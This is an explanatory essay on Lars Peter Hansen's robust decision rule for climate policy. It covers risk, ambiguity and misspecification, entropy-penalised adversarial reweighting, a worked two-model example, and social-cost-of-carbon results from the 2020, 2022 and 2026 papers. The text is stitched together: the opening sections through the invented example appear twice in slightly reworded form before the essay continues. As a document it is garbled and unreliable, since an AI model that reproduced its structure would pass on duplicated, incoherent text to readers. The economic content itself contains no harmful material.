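# Lars Peter Hansen's climate economics as a guide to policy under deep uncertainty

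## Climate policy when the probabilities are in doubt

Lars Peter Hansen, an economist at the University of Chicago, builds models of climate policy with Michael Barnett, William Brock and, in later work, Hong Zhang. They are designed for a government that does not fully trust any set of probabilities about how the climate will respond to emissions or how much the warming will cost. The approach belongs to decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, and borrows tools from control engineering and finance. A policymaker starts with a best guess about how much weight each available model deserves, then picks the policy that does best after allowing for ways that the guess and the models themselves could be badly wrong.

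Hansen came to climate from econometrics and asset pricing. He won the 2013 Nobel prize in economics for the generalized method of moments, a statistical technique for testing one part of an economic model, such as the link between asset prices and the wider economy, without having to specify everything else. When he and others applied it to financial markets, they found that the standard models could not account for periods when investors demanded unusually high compensation for bearing uncertainty. Those models assumed that investors know the true probabilities. In *Interview with Lars Peter Hansen* (Clement 2015), Hansen compared that assumption to rolling dice, where everyone knows the odds, and said that people in a complicated economy have to guess them.

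Governments setting climate policy have little relevant history to go on, since no one has observed a modern world economy at three degrees of warming. In his lecture slides *Robust Policy Assessment and Intertemporal Valuation*, Hansen (2026) describes a tension between our limited understanding of how policy affects the economy and the demand from the public and policymakers for precise answers. Researchers gravitate towards questions with plenty of data, but data tend to be scarce on some of the questions that matter for policy.

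He had made the case at more length in a 2018 essay for Chicago Booth, *Purely Evidence-Based Policy Doesn't Exist*. He argued that nobody can draw policy conclusions from evidence without a model, and that careful people using different models can read the same evidence in opposite ways. For example, the economic historians Joel Mokyr and Robert Gordon know the same record of past invention but disagree about whether it will continue. Models that agree can also be wrong. Before 2008, central banks' models typically gave the financial sector a passive role, and the size of the crisis took many economists by surprise. On climate, Hansen rejected waiting for certainty, because waiting could be very costly and the possibility of bad outcomes is reason enough to act. He also rejected playing down the uncertainty in public for fear that it will excuse inaction.

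That is a claim about prudence and includes no calculation. Nearly every policy could turn out badly, so the mere possibility of a bad outcome cannot determine how much to cut emissions or how fast. The decision rule is an attempt to provide the missing calculation.

### Risk, ambiguity and misspecification

Barnett, Brock and Hansen (2020), in *Pricing Uncertainty Induced by Climate Change*, split uncertainty into three components, and Hansen's later work keeps the split.

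Risk is uncertainty within a model, where outcomes are unknown but their probabilities are known. For example, a climate model that gives the right distribution for random year-to-year swings in temperature can't predict how warm a particular year will be, but it does give the odds.

Ambiguity is uncertainty about how much weight each model deserves. Climate models disagree, for instance, about climate sensitivity, which in these papers means the warming caused by each trillion tons of carbon emitted. (Climate scientists more often use the term for the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide.) Barnett and colleagues took their range of values from MacDougall, Swart and Knutti's comparison of models. The average was 1.72°C per trillion tons, the 5th percentile 0.88 and the 95th 2.52. The two ends of that range imply very different carbon budgets for the same temperature limit. Historical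 data do not resolve this disagreement, because such estimates shift substantially with the prior, the probabilities a researcher assumes before looking at the data.

Misspecification is uncertainty about the models themselves, each of which may give wrong probabilities in unknown ways. Barnett and colleagues treat warming as proportional to cumulative emissions, an approximation from climate science that they call stark. It leaves out short-lived temperature changes and may leave out other important factors no one has thought of. Adding more models does not solve this problem, because each new one is also a simplification.

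Hansen divides what people in policy often call "deep uncertainty" into ambiguity and misspecification. In *Risk, ambiguity, and misspecification* (2023), Hansen and Sargent describe ambiguity as doubt about the prior over models, and misspecification as doubt about the likelihood, the probabilities that a given model assigns to outcomes. A planner who doubts the prior tries other weights on the same models, while one who doubts the likelihood has to alter the probabilities inside each model.

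### The planner and the price of carbon

The planner in these papers is an imagined single decision-maker who chooses policy for society. In the 2020 model, the planner divides output among consumption, investment in capital and the search for new fossil fuel reserves. The planner also decides how much carbon to emit, given that emissions bring useful energy now but cause warming later.

A damage function is an assumed curve linking warming to economic loss. Barnett and colleagues used two. The gentle one roughly follows the work of William Nordhaus, with a loss of about 2 percent at three degrees. The severe one is identical up to a threshold temperature and then much steeper. They describe their treatment of damages as ad hoc, and it could hardly be otherwise, since the curves differ only at temperatures for which no one has observations. Uncertainty about damages also multiplies uncertainty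 about climate sensitivity. High sensitivity does far more harm if the steep curve is right, so adding up the two uncertainties separately would mislead.

Solving the planner's problem gives the social cost of carbon, which is the harm to society, in money, of emitting one more ton. Within the model, it is the rate at which the planner would trade consumption against emissions, and in principle a government could charge it as a tax. Barnett and colleagues don't address how to spend the revenue or coordinate between countries, and they share other economists' worries about taking the computed dollar figures literally. They mainly use the number to judge which sources of uncertainty matter for policy, by seeing how much it changes when they allow for each one.

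### The decision rule

The conventional way to handle several models is to average each policy's loss across them, weighted by the planner's starting probabilities (the baseline probabilities), and choose the policy with the lowest average. This is fine if the planner trusts those probabilities. At the other extreme, a planner could judge every policy by the worst model, but then the most alarming model would determine the choice, however implausible it was.

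Hansen's rule lies between these and is structured as a game. The planner picks a policy, and an imagined adversary responds with the probabilities that harm it most, subject to a penalty for departing from the baseline. The planner anticipates this response and chooses the policy that gives the best result given it. The adversary is a systematic way to find which errors in the probabilities would do harm, and using it does not assume that nature is hostile.

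The adversary's penalty is the penalty parameter, ξ, times relative entropy, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. If the baseline gives model i the weight pᵢ and the adversary gives it qᵢ, relative entropy is the sum over models of qᵢ·log(qᵢ/pᵢ). It is zero when the two sets of weights agree and grows as they separate. Hansen explains in *Navigating Uncertainty* that measures of this type are used because they are small for models that are hard to tell apart on historical evidence. The penalty is therefore small when the adversary moves to alternatives that the data could not rule out, and large when it moves to ones that the data would have shown to be wrong.

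Take ambiguity first, and write Lᵢ for the loss from a policy if model i is right. The adversary wants to make

sum of qᵢLᵢ − ξ · sum of qᵢ·log(qᵢ/pᵢ)

as large as possible, with the weights adding up to one. At the best choice, moving a little weight from one model to another must gain nothing, so Lᵢ − ξ·log(qᵢ/pᵢ) has to be the same for every model. Rearranging gives

qᵢ proportional to pᵢ · exp(Lᵢ/ξ).

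Each model keeps its baseline weight, scaled up by an exponential in the loss it predicts. Putting these weights back into the adversary's objective gives the policy's score:

score = ξ · log( sum of pᵢ · exp(Lᵢ/ξ) ).

The robust policy is the one with the lowest score. The papers write this in terms of welfare, which the adversary minimises, so only the signs differ. In the full climate model, the game runs continuously through time, and Lᵢ becomes the rate at which the planner's future welfare deteriorates under model i.

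When ξ is very large, the penalty on departures is so heavy that the adversary keeps to the baseline, and the score is the ordinary average. When ξ is close to zero, there is almost no penalty, and the score approaches the loss under the worst model. A smaller ξ therefore means more aversion to uncertainty. Economists dispute how to set ξ because it describes the planner's attitude, not a measurable fact about the climate.

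Under this formula, a model with a baseline weight of zero keeps a weight of zero whatever loss it predicts. The rule therefore protects against giving the listed models the wrong weights, but it cannot add a model that nobody listed.

### An invented example

Suppose there are two climate models, one mild and one severe, with equal baseline weights. In this made-up example, emitting more causes a loss of 1 if the mild model is right and 5 if the severe one is. Cutting emissions early causes a loss of 2.9 under the mild model and 3.3 under the severe one. The average loss is 3.0 for emitting more and 3.1 for cutting early, so a planner who minimizes the average loss will choose to emit more.

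With ξ set to 4, the adversary responds to policy 1 by raising the weight on the severe model from 0.50 to 0.73. This raises the expected loss to 3.92, and subtracting a penalty of 0.44 for the relative entropy of 0.11 leaves a score of 3.48. Putting all the weight on the severe model would raise the loss to 5 but incur a penalty of 2.77, for a net 2.23, so the adversary stops well short of that. Policy 2 gives the adversary little to exploit, so the weight on the severe model rises only to 0.52 and the score is 3.105. Because this score is lower than policy 1's, the robust planner chooses policy 2 and cuts early.

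| ξ | Score of policy 1 (emit more) | Score of policy 2 (cut early) | Weight on severe model under policy 1 | Robust choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.325 | 3.120 | 0.98 | Policy 2 |
| 4 | 3.480 | 3.105 | 0.73 | Policy 2 |
| 10 | 3.199 | 3.102 | 0.60 | Policy 2 |
| 100 | 3.020 | 3.100 | 0.51 | Policy 1 |

The preferred choice switches from policy 2 to policy 1 as ξ rises past about 20. For large ξ, a policy's score is roughly its average loss plus the variance of its loss across models divided by 2ξ. The variance is 4 for policy 1 and 0.04 for policy 2, so this second term adds about 2/ξ to policy 1's score and almost nothing to policy 2's. At a ξ of 20, the term adds 0.1 to policy 1's score, which offsets its 0.1 lower average loss.

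The rule favours early cuts here because I gave them the narrow spread of losses, so this example doesn't show that the rule favours early cuts in general.

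## Climate policy when the probabilities are in doubt

Lars Peter Hansen is an economist at the University of Chicago. With Michael Barnett, William Brock and, in later work, Hong Zhang, he builds models of climate policy for a government that does not fully trust any set of probabilities about how the climate will respond to emissions or how much the warming will cost. The approach is part of decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, and borrows tools from control engineering and finance. The government starts with a best guess about how much weight each available model deserves, then picks the policy that does best after allowing for how badly wrong that guess, and the models themselves, could be.

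Hansen came to climate from econometrics and asset pricing. He won the 2013 Nobel prize in economics for the generalized method of moments, a statistical technique for testing one part of an economic model (the link between asset prices and the wider economy, say) without having to specify the rest. When he and others applied it to financial markets, they found that the standard models could not account for periods when investors demanded unusually high compensation for bearing uncertainty. Those models assumed that investors know the true probabilities. In *Interview with Lars Peter Hansen* (Clement, 2015), he compared that assumption to rolling dice, where everyone knows the odds, and said that people in a complicated economy have to guess at them.

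Governments setting climate policy are in the same position, with less relevant history to go on. In *Robust Policy Assessment and Intertemporal Valuation*, Hansen (2026) described a tension between our limited understanding of how policy affects the economy and the demand from the public and policymakers for precise answers. Researchers tend to study questions with plenty of data, but data tend to be scarce on some of the questions that matter for policy, such as how a modern world economy would fare at three degrees of warming, which no one has observed.

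He had made the case at more length in a 2018 essay for Chicago Booth, *Purely Evidence-Based Policy Doesn't Exist*. He argued that nobody can draw policy conclusions from evidence without a model, and that careful people using different models can read the same evidence in opposite ways. His example was the economic historians Joel Mokyr and Robert Gordon, who know the same record of past invention but disagree about whether it will continue. Agreement among models doesn't guarantee that they are right either. Before 2008, the models that central banks used typically gave the financial sector a passive role, and the size of the crisis took many economists by surprise. On climate, Hansen argued against waiting for certainty, because waiting could be very costly and the possibility of bad outcomes is reason enough to act. He also argued against playing down the uncertainty in public for fear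 that it will excuse inaction.

That is a claim about prudence and involves no calculation. Nearly every policy could turn out badly, so the mere possibility of a bad outcome cannot settle how much to cut emissions or how fast. The decision rule is an attempt to provide the missing calculation.

### Risk, ambiguity and misspecification

Barnett, Brock and Hansen (2020), in *Pricing Uncertainty Induced by Climate Change*, split uncertainty into three components, and Hansen's later work keeps the split.

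Risk is uncertainty within a model, where the probabilities are known but the outcome is not. For example, even if a climate model gives the right distribution for random year-to-year swings in temperature, nobody can say how warm a particular year will be.

Ambiguity is uncertainty about how much weight each model deserves. Climate models disagree, for instance, about climate sensitivity, which in these papers means the warming from each trillion tons of carbon emitted. (Climate scientists more often use the term for the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide.) Barnett and colleagues took their range of values from a comparison of models by MacDougall, Swart and Knutti. The average was 1.72°C per trillion tons, the 5th percentile 0.88 and the 95th 2.52. The two ends of that range imply very different carbon budgets for the same temperature limit. Historical data do not settle which value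 is right, because such estimates can shift substantially with the prior, the probabilities a researcher assumes before looking at the data.

Misspecification is uncertainty about the models themselves, each of which may give wrong probabilities in unknown ways. Barnett and colleagues, for example, treat warming as proportional to cumulative emissions, an approximation from climate science that they call stark. It leaves out short-lived temperature changes and may leave out other important factors no one has thought of. Adding more models does not solve this, because each new one is also a simplification.

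Hansen divides what people in policy often call "deep uncertainty" into ambiguity and misspecification. In *Risk, ambiguity, and misspecification* (2023), Hansen and Sargent describe ambiguity statistically as doubt about the prior over models, and misspecification as doubt about the likelihood, the probabilities that a given model assigns to outcomes. A planner who doubts the prior tries other weights on the same models, while one who doubts the likelihood has to alter the probabilities inside each model.

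### The planner and the price of carbon

The planner in these papers is an imagined single decision-maker who chooses policy for society. In the 2020 model, the planner divides output among consumption, investment in capital and the search for new fossil fuel reserves, and decides how much carbon to emit. Burning fossil fuels provides useful energy now, but the emissions cause warming later.

A damage function is an assumed curve that converts warming into economic loss. Barnett and colleagues used two. The gentle one roughly follows the work of the economist William Nordhaus, with a loss of about 2 percent at three degrees. The severe one is identical up to a threshold temperature and then much steeper. Barnett and colleagues call their treatment of damages ad hoc, which is almost unavoidable because the curves differ mostly at levels of warming for which there are no observations. Adding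 up the uncertainties about climate sensitivity and damages separately would also mislead, because they multiply. A high sensitivity does far more harm if the steep curve is right.

The solution to the planner's problem gives the social cost of carbon, which is the harm to society, in money, of emitting one more ton. Within the model, it is the rate at which the planner would trade consumption against emissions, and in principle a government could charge it as a tax. Barnett and colleagues don't address how to use the revenue or coordinate between countries, and they share other researchers' worries about taking the dollar figures literally. They mainly use the number to judge which sources of uncertainty matter for policy, by looking at how much it changes when they allow for each source.

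### The decision rule

A planner with several models conventionally averages the loss from each policy across them, weighting each model by its baseline (starting) probability, and chooses the policy with the lowest average. This is fine if the planner trusts those probabilities. At the other extreme, a planner could judge every policy by the worst model on the list, but then the most alarming model would determine policy however implausible it was.

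Hansen's rule lies between these and takes the form of a game. The planner picks a policy, and an imagined adversary then picks the probabilities that do it the most harm, subject to a penalty for departing from the baseline. The planner anticipates this response and chooses the policy that does best against it. The adversary is a disciplined way to find out which errors in the probabilities would do harm, and using it doesn't assume that nature is hostile.

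The adversary's penalty is the parameter ξ times relative entropy, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. If the baseline gives model i the weight pᵢ and the adversary gives it qᵢ, relative entropy is the sum over models of qᵢ·log(qᵢ/pᵢ). It is zero when the two sets of weights agree and grows as they move apart. Hansen explains in *Navigating Uncertainty* that measures of this type are used because they are small for models that are hard to tell apart on historical evidence. The penalty is therefore small when the adversary moves to alternatives that past data could not rule out, and large when it moves to ones that the data would have ruled out.

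For ambiguity, write Lᵢ for the loss from a policy if model i is right. The adversary wants to make

sum of qᵢ·Lᵢ − ξ · sum of qᵢ·log(qᵢ/pᵢ)

as large as possible, with the weights adding up to one. At the best choice, moving a little weight from one model to another must gain nothing, so Lᵢ − ξ·log(qᵢ/pᵢ) has to be the same for every model. Rearranging gives

qᵢ proportional to pᵢ · exp(Lᵢ/ξ).

Each model keeps its baseline weight, scaled by an exponential in the loss it predicts. Putting these weights back into the adversary's objective gives the policy's score:

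score = ξ · log( sum of pᵢ · exp(Lᵢ/ξ) ).

The robust policy is the one with the lowest score. (The papers write this in terms of welfare, which the adversary minimises, so only the signs differ.) In the full climate model, the game runs continuously through time, and Lᵢ is replaced by the rate at which the planner's future welfare deteriorates under model i.

When ξ is very large, the penalty for departing from the baseline is so heavy that the adversary keeps to it, and the score is the ordinary average. When ξ is close to zero, the penalty nearly disappears and the score approaches the loss under the worst model. A smaller ξ therefore means more aversion to uncertainty. Because ξ describes the planner's attitude, it cannot be measured from climate data, and economists dispute how to set it.

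Under the formula, a model with a baseline weight of zero keeps a weight of zero, whatever loss it predicts. Reweighting therefore protects the planner against trusting the listed models in the wrong proportions, but not against leaving a model off the list.

### An invented example

Suppose two climate models, one mild and one severe, have equal baseline weights, and the choice is between emitting more and cutting emissions early. Emitting more leads to a loss of 1 if the mild model is right and 5 if the severe one is. Cutting early leads to a loss of 2.9 under the mild model and 3.3 under the severe one. The average loss is 3.0 for emitting more and 3.1 for cutting early, so a planner who minimizes it will choose to emit more.

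With ξ set to 4, the adversary responds to policy 1 by raising the weight on the severe model from 0.50 to 0.73, which raises the expected loss to 3.92. The relative entropy of 0.11 carries a penalty of 0.44, leaving a score of 3.48. Putting all the weight on the severe model would raise the loss to 5 but carry a penalty of 2.77, for a score of only 2.23, so the adversary stops well short of that. Policy 2 gives the adversary little to exploit, and the weight on the severe model rises only to 0.52. Its score of 3.105 is lower than policy 1's, so the robust planner cuts early.

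| ξ | Score of policy 1 (emit more) | Score of policy 2 (cut early) | Weight on severe model under policy 1 | Robust choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.325 | 3.120 | 0.98 | Policy 2 |
| 4 | 3.480 | 3.105 | 0.73 | Policy 2 |
| 10 | 3.199 | 3.102 | 0.60 | Policy 2 |
| 100 | 3.020 | 3.100 | 0.51 | Policy 1 |

The choice switches at a ξ of about 20. For large ξ, the score is roughly the average loss plus the variance of the loss across models divided by 2ξ. The variance is 4 for policy 1 and 0.04 for policy 2, so the variance term adds about 2/ξ to policy 1's score and almost nothing to policy 2's. At a ξ of 20, the addition to policy 1's score is 0.1, which equals its advantage in average loss. Values of ξ are meaningful only relative to the scale of the losses. Multiplying every loss by ten would move the switch to about 200.

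The robust planner prefers early cuts here because they have the narrower spread of losses. If the models disagreed mainly about the cost of abandoning fossil fuels, early cuts could have the wider spread, and the same formula would penalise them. Whether aversion to uncertainty favours early action therefore depends on the climate and the economy, and has to be worked out using the full models.

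### Shifting the shocks

To account for misspecification, the adversary changes the shocks within each model. The climate and the economy receive random shocks that average zero, and the adversary may shift that average. Suppose welfare falls by s for each unit that a shock worsens. A shift of size h then lowers welfare by s·h, and the adversary incurs a penalty of ξ·h²/2, which is again ξ times relative entropy when the shock follows a standard normal distribution. The most harmful shift, net of the penalty, is h = s/ξ, which lowers the policy's score by s²/(2ξ).

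So the shift is largest for the shocks to which welfare is most exposed. With ξ at 4 and an exposure of 2, the shift is 0.5 and the charge is 0.5. Halving the exposure cuts the charge to a quarter of that, 0.125. A planner with this worry will give up something to reduce exposure even if the shocks look harmless on average. The worry is reasonable because ordinary noise in the data can hide a small persistent shift for a long time.

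Barnett and colleagues give the adjustments for ambiguity and misspecification separate penalty parameters, so a planner can distrust the weights on the models more than the models themselves, or the reverse. In their 2020 calculations they switched off the misspecification adjustment to simplify the model, and they planned to compare the effects of the two adjustments in later work.

### Probabilities that nobody believes

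Uncertainty-adjusted probabilities, in Hansen's terms, are the ones the adversary chooses in response to the robust policy. The 0.73 in the example is not one of them, because the adversary chose it in response to a policy that the planner rejected. Suppose the planner could also blend the two policies, with losses blending in proportion. At a ξ of 4, the best blend is about 99 percent policy 2, and the adversary responds to it by giving the severe model a probability of 0.53. Both policies then have the same average loss, 3.11, so a planner who simply averaged losses with those probabilities could not improve on the blend. More generally, under suitable technical conditions, the robust policy is also the best policy for a planner who averages losses using the adjusted probabilities.

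Barnett and colleagues say explicitly that the altered probabilities do not represent the planner's beliefs, and Hansen repeats the point in 2026. The planner's best guess in the example is still fifty-fifty. The papers borrow their mathematics from finance, where traders similarly price options using probabilities adjusted for risk, which nobody takes as forecasts.

Barnett and colleagues use the adjusted probabilities for pricing here too. They calculate the social cost of carbon by adding up the future harm from one more ton of emissions, discounted to the present and averaged with the adjusted probabilities. Subtracting the same sum calculated with the baseline probabilities gives the part of the price that comes from distrust of the baseline, which was substantial in the climate models. The adjusted probabilities are also a check on the planner. If a value of ξ implies probabilities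 that no informed person would entertain, that is a reason to think ξ is too low.

### Where the rule came from

The core idea comes from robust control theory, a branch of engineering with roots in the 1970s that designs controllers to keep working when the engineer's model of the machine is somewhat wrong. Hansen and Thomas Sargent brought it into economics in work from 2001 onwards, with a decision-maker who has one model, doubts it, and guards against nearby alternatives under an entropy penalty. They later extended this to several models at once. Other theorists had used the 2001 work to motivate new axioms. In their 2023 paper, Hansen and Sargent showed that, in their own statistical framework, those axioms express doubt about the prior, although the original concern had been misspecification. They then set out preferences that include both.

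*Aversion to ambiguity and model misspecification in dynamic stochastic environments* (Hansen and Miao, 2018) shows how to preserve aversion to ambiguity in continuous time, the setting for climate models of this kind. Continuous time is the limit of ever shorter steps. Over a very short step, switching from one model to another changes expected welfare very little, but a fixed entropy penalty for reweighting the models stays the same size. In the limit, the adversary therefore leaves the weights unchanged, and aversion to ambiguity vanishes from the model. Hansen and Miao preserved the aversion by making the penalty shrink in proportion to the length of the step. They conceded that this fix looks ad hoc in a one-period problem and justified it by how uncertainty builds up over many periods. They also showed that the log-average-exponential score is a special case of "smooth ambiguity" preferences,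 which Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji had proposed in 2005 on different grounds.

The rule still lacked a foundation for treating fear of misspecification separately from ambiguity. *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues, 2025) supplied one through axioms, basic conditions on how a sensible person ranks options. The decision-maker, in the paper's example a policymaker with several climate models, has a set of "structured" models based on scientific reasoning and fears that none is correct. The decision-maker therefore also considers "unstructured" alternatives, probability distributions with no scientific reasoning behind them, solely to test how badly the structured models could fail. The penalty on an alternative grows with its distance from the nearest structured model. Under the key axiom, caution, the decision-maker chooses a sure outcome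 over an uncertain one unless the uncertain one is at least as good under every structured model, after allowing for misspecification.

Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues' 2025 paper does not exactly match the climate papers. In its main version, the decision-maker puts no baseline weights on the structured models and guards against the worst of them, whereas Barnett and colleagues' planner starts from baseline weights and incurs a penalty for departing from them. It also extends the analysis to a version with Bayesian weights. The paper's main result most directly supports the climate rule's treatment of misspecification, while the treatment of ambiguity relies more on Hansen and Miao.

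## What the climate models found about acting early

Hansen and his coauthors have applied the rule in three climate models, published in 2020, 2022 and 2026. In all three, a planner who distrusts the baseline probabilities does more about climate change at the start than one who trusts them. In the first two models, the planner can respond only by emitting less. In the third, the planner can also pay for research into clean energy, and most of the extra effort goes into that research.

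### Half the price of carbon

In the 2020 model, the gentle and severe damage curves have equal baseline probabilities. Climate sensitivity follows a bell curve with a mean of 1.73°C per trillion tons of carbon and a standard deviation of 0.493. Barnett and colleagues left out misspecification, so the results reflect only ambiguity.

A little algebra shows why the two uncertainties multiply. Write β for sensitivity, F for cumulative emissions, T for the threshold and g for the steepness of the severe curve. Warming is βF, and the severe curve adds ½·g·(βF − T)² to the logarithm of damages, so once warming passes T, one more ton adds

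g · β · (βF − T).

Under the gentle curve, g is zero, so there is no extra harm. Under the severe one, β matters in two ways. A high sensitivity makes the new ton cause more warming, and it also means that earlier tons have already pushed the temperature further up the steep part of the curve. If, for illustration, T is 2°C and cumulative emissions reach 1.5 trillion tons, the expression is zero at a sensitivity of 0.88, 1.03g at 1.73 and 4.49g at 2.52. Under the severe curve, then, going from the average sensitivity to one 46 percent higher more than quadruples the extra harm.

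Uncertainty accounts for roughly half of the social cost of carbon in this model, yet the adjusted odds on the damage curves change surprisingly little. The probability of the gentle curve stays at 0.50 for the first 50 years, while warming is still too low for the curves to differ much, then falls to 0.46 after 75 years and 0.42 after 100.

Most of the adjustment is to climate sensitivity. Moving the damage odds from 0.50 to 0.42 has a relative entropy of only about 0.013, compared with 0.197 for the whole adjustment at year 100. The adversary does the most harm by pairing a high sensitivity with the severe curve, so it shifts the sensitivities sharply upward under that curve and much less under the gentle one.

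Barnett and colleagues also treated the severe curve as certain. Emissions and the social cost of carbon were close to those under even odds. When they treated the gentle curve as certain instead, emissions were higher and the social cost of carbon was lower. At this level of aversion, then, a fifty-fifty chance of severe damages justifies nearly the same policy as certainty of them. This result depends on their value of ξ, which they chose for illustration. A larger value would move the even-odds policy towards the midpoint between the policies for the two certain cases.

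In the main version, warming reduces consumption but does not affect the growth of capital. In a variant, warming slows that growth, based on estimates by Burke, Davis and Diffenbaugh from cross-country data. Slower growth this year lowers output in every later year, so the harm accumulates and the model's results become extreme. Even a planner who trusts the probabilities immediately cuts emissions to 2.4 billion tons of carbon a year, against roughly 10 billion today, and the social cost of carbon starts at $240 a ton (in 2010 dollars). With aversion to ambiguity, emissions start at 1.4 billion tons. The social cost starts at $411, of which $209 is the uncertainty component, and reaches $3,244 after a century.

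Barnett and colleagues were sceptical of these figures because evidence from hot, poor countries may overstate the damage to growth elsewhere. They presented the variant as a reason to study damages more closely.

### Caution before the news arrives

The planner in the 2020 model never learns which damage curve is right. The model therefore leaves out an obvious argument for delay, that a government could wait for better information and cut emissions sharply only if damages turn out to be severe. *Climate Change Uncertainty Spillover in the Macroeconomy* (Barnett, Brock and Hansen, 2022) uses a model in which the planner eventually learns which curve is right.

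Barnett, Brock and Hansen split the climate side into a carbon channel (how emissions change the carbon in the atmosphere) and a temperature channel (how that carbon changes the temperature), with damages as a third channel. In the working-paper version (2021), they simulated how atmospheric carbon responds to a pulse of 100 billion tons in nine carbon models, then fed each response into 16 temperature models, giving 144 combinations. Warming peaks about a decade after the pulse and then stays nearly flat, which gives some support for treating the warming from each ton as permanent. They averaged each combination's response over time to get a single sensitivity, and gave all 144 equal baseline weight.

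To find out which part of the climate system causes the spread, they averaged over the temperature models to isolate the carbon models, then did the reverse. The temperature models disagreed more. *Uncertainty, Social Valuation, and Climate Change Policy* (Barnett, Brock and colleagues, 2026) uses the same 144 combinations in a later model, where uncertainty about damages matters more for policy than uncertainty about carbon and temperature together.

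The 2022 model has 20 damage curves, which are equally likely at the baseline and differ in how steep they eventually become. The planner learns which one is right at a random moment, which tends to come sooner in a warmer world. The chance of learning is zero below 1.5°C, about 2 percent a year at 1.6°C, 8 percent at 1.7°C, 18 percent at 1.8°C and a third at 1.9°C, and the planner is almost certain to know by 2°C. Learning earlier is worse, because the curve can start to steepen from the temperature at which the planner learns. Waiting for information is therefore risky in this model, because the planner can learn how bad severe warming would be only by letting the world warm to the point where the severe damages may begin.

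The planner cuts emissions even at temperatures too low for any news to arrive. With ξ set to 1 for misspecification, emissions at those temperatures are about 20 percent lower than under the baseline probabilities. The social cost of carbon is 20 to 30 percent higher. The adversary produces these results by raising the average climate sensitivity and tilting the odds towards steeper damage curves. Reweighting the climate models adds about 0.26°C per trillion tons to the sensitivity, and misspecification adds another 0.07. Barnett and colleagues thought the tilt at a ξ of 0.3 was arguably extreme, but found the tilts at 1 and 5 much harder to dismiss.

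Once the planner learns the curve, emissions jump if it is one of the few gentlest and fall for most of the others. So for most curves, the early cuts move emissions in the direction the planner will later want anyway. If the planner learns the curve between 1.75 and 2.25°C of warming, rather than between 1.5 and 2°C, the cuts come later but the results are otherwise very similar.

The social cost of carbon is commonly calculated with separate modules for socioeconomics, climate, damages and discounting, as the US National Academies recommended in 2017. Barnett and colleagues argue that this approach misses part of the cost, because the uncertainty adjustment depends on the climate and the damages jointly.

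### Paying for a way out

Neither of these models lets the planner develop a clean technology. The 2026 model, for which Hong Zhang joined the other three, adds research into a technology, such as nuclear fusion, that may one day make production fully clean. Research spending builds a stock of knowledge, with diminishing returns. The yearly chance of a discovery is proportional to that stock and starts at about 1.2 percent. A discovery ends emissions at once, but until then, cutting them to zero would cost half of output.

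The planner learns which of 20 damage curves is right when warming reaches a point somewhere between 1.5°C and 2.5°C. The model allows for misspecification, so the adversary can change the chances of a discovery and of bad news about damages, as well as the shocks to the economy.

Barnett and colleagues report a social cost of global warming, which is the harm to society from a small rise in temperature rather than from one more ton of carbon. They measure it in units of consumption, and all the figures below are for the starting date.

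| ξ | Social cost of global warming | Research, share of output | Emissions, billion tons of carbon a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∞ (trusts the baseline) | 54.7 | 0.63% | 9.32 |
| 0.1 | 94.6 | 1.44% | 9.01 |
| 0.05 | 187.3 | 3.34% | 8.48 |

From the first row of the table to the last, the cost of warming more than triples and research rises fivefold, but emissions fall by only 9 percent. The model's parameters imply that a planner who ignored climate change would emit about 10.2 billion tons, so even the most averse planner in the table starts with a cut of about 17 percent.

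The values of ξ cannot be compared directly with those in the 2022 paper, because the two models measure welfare on different scales. A ξ of 5 in the older model and 0.05 in the newer one both correspond to a risk aversion of 21 in a standard asset-pricing model, which is high but not unheard of in finance research. The 20 percent cut in the 2022 paper, at a ξ of 1, therefore came from a planner much more averse to misspecification than any in the table. This is probably part of why emissions respond less here.

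To find out which doubts matter, Barnett and colleagues let the adversary alter one group of probabilities at a time.

| What the planner doubts | Cost of warming, ξ = 0.1 | Cost of warming, ξ = 0.05 | Research share, ξ = 0.1 | Research share, ξ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54.7 | 54.7 | 0.63% | 0.63% |
| Climate models | 54.6 | 54.6 | 0.63% | 0.64% |
| Damages | 57.1 | 59.5 | 0.67% | 0.71% |
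| Productivity of capital | 54.2 | 53.5 | 0.61% | 0.58% |
| Technology | 84.2 | 133.4 | 1.23% | 2.23% |
| All of these | 94.6 | 187.3 | 1.44% | 3.34% |

At a ξ of 0.1, doubt about technology alone produces about three-quarters of the total increase in the cost of warming and the same share of the increase in research. At 0.05, it produces about three-fifths of each. The separate effects don't add up to the total. At 0.05, the four changes in the cost of warming sum to about 82, compared with 133 when the planner has all the doubts at once. A plausible reason is that severe damages are much worse if the clean technology is also late.

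Doubt about the climate models has almost no effect here, whereas doubts about climate and damages made up half the social cost of carbon in the 2020 paper. One difference is that the planner in the 2020 paper had no prospect of a technology that would end emissions. Another is the penalty for reweighting the climate models, which Barnett and colleagues set so that its initial effect matched that of a general misspecification of the temperature equation. This moved the average sensitivity only from 1.86 to 1.89 or 1.95, compared with a shift of 0.26 in the 2022 paper. Doubt about the climate models would presumably have a larger effect if the planner worried more about those models in particular.

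The amount of research also depends heavily on what it would cost to stop emitting without a discovery. If the cost is a tenth of output, as in models closer to Nordhaus's, research still rises with aversion, but only from 0.31 percent of output for a planner who trusts the baseline to 0.64 percent at a ξ of 0.05. Research also rose with aversion under different assumptions about its productivity and in a version that required two discoveries in a row. I would therefore put much more weight on the direction of the effect than on the 3.34 percent figure.

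### Act now or wait

The 2026 planner acts early but holds back some emissions cuts until the damages are clearer. News about damages most often comes around year 38, after the planner has been cutting emissions and funding research for decades. Median emissions then fall by a further 10 to 12 percent.

Research spending changes more when the news arrives. At a ξ of 0.1, the median just before the news is 3.1 percent of output, and the 10th and 90th percentiles are 2.7 and 3.6 percent. Just after it, the median is 3.8 percent and those percentiles are 0.6 and 6.6 percent. The planner drops most of the research after good news and does a lot more after bad news. At a ξ of 0.05, the median falls slightly, from 5.9 to 5.4 percent, presumably because the planner had already been spending heavily in case the news was bad.

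A method from Hansen and Souganidis (2025) helps explain why the planner spends so much before knowing the damages. It values a small addition to the stock of knowledge by its discounted future effects, much as Barnett and colleagues priced a ton of carbon in 2020. Here it separates that value into the direct effect on consumption, the benefit of making a discovery more likely, and the value the extra knowledge still has after the news or a discovery arrives.

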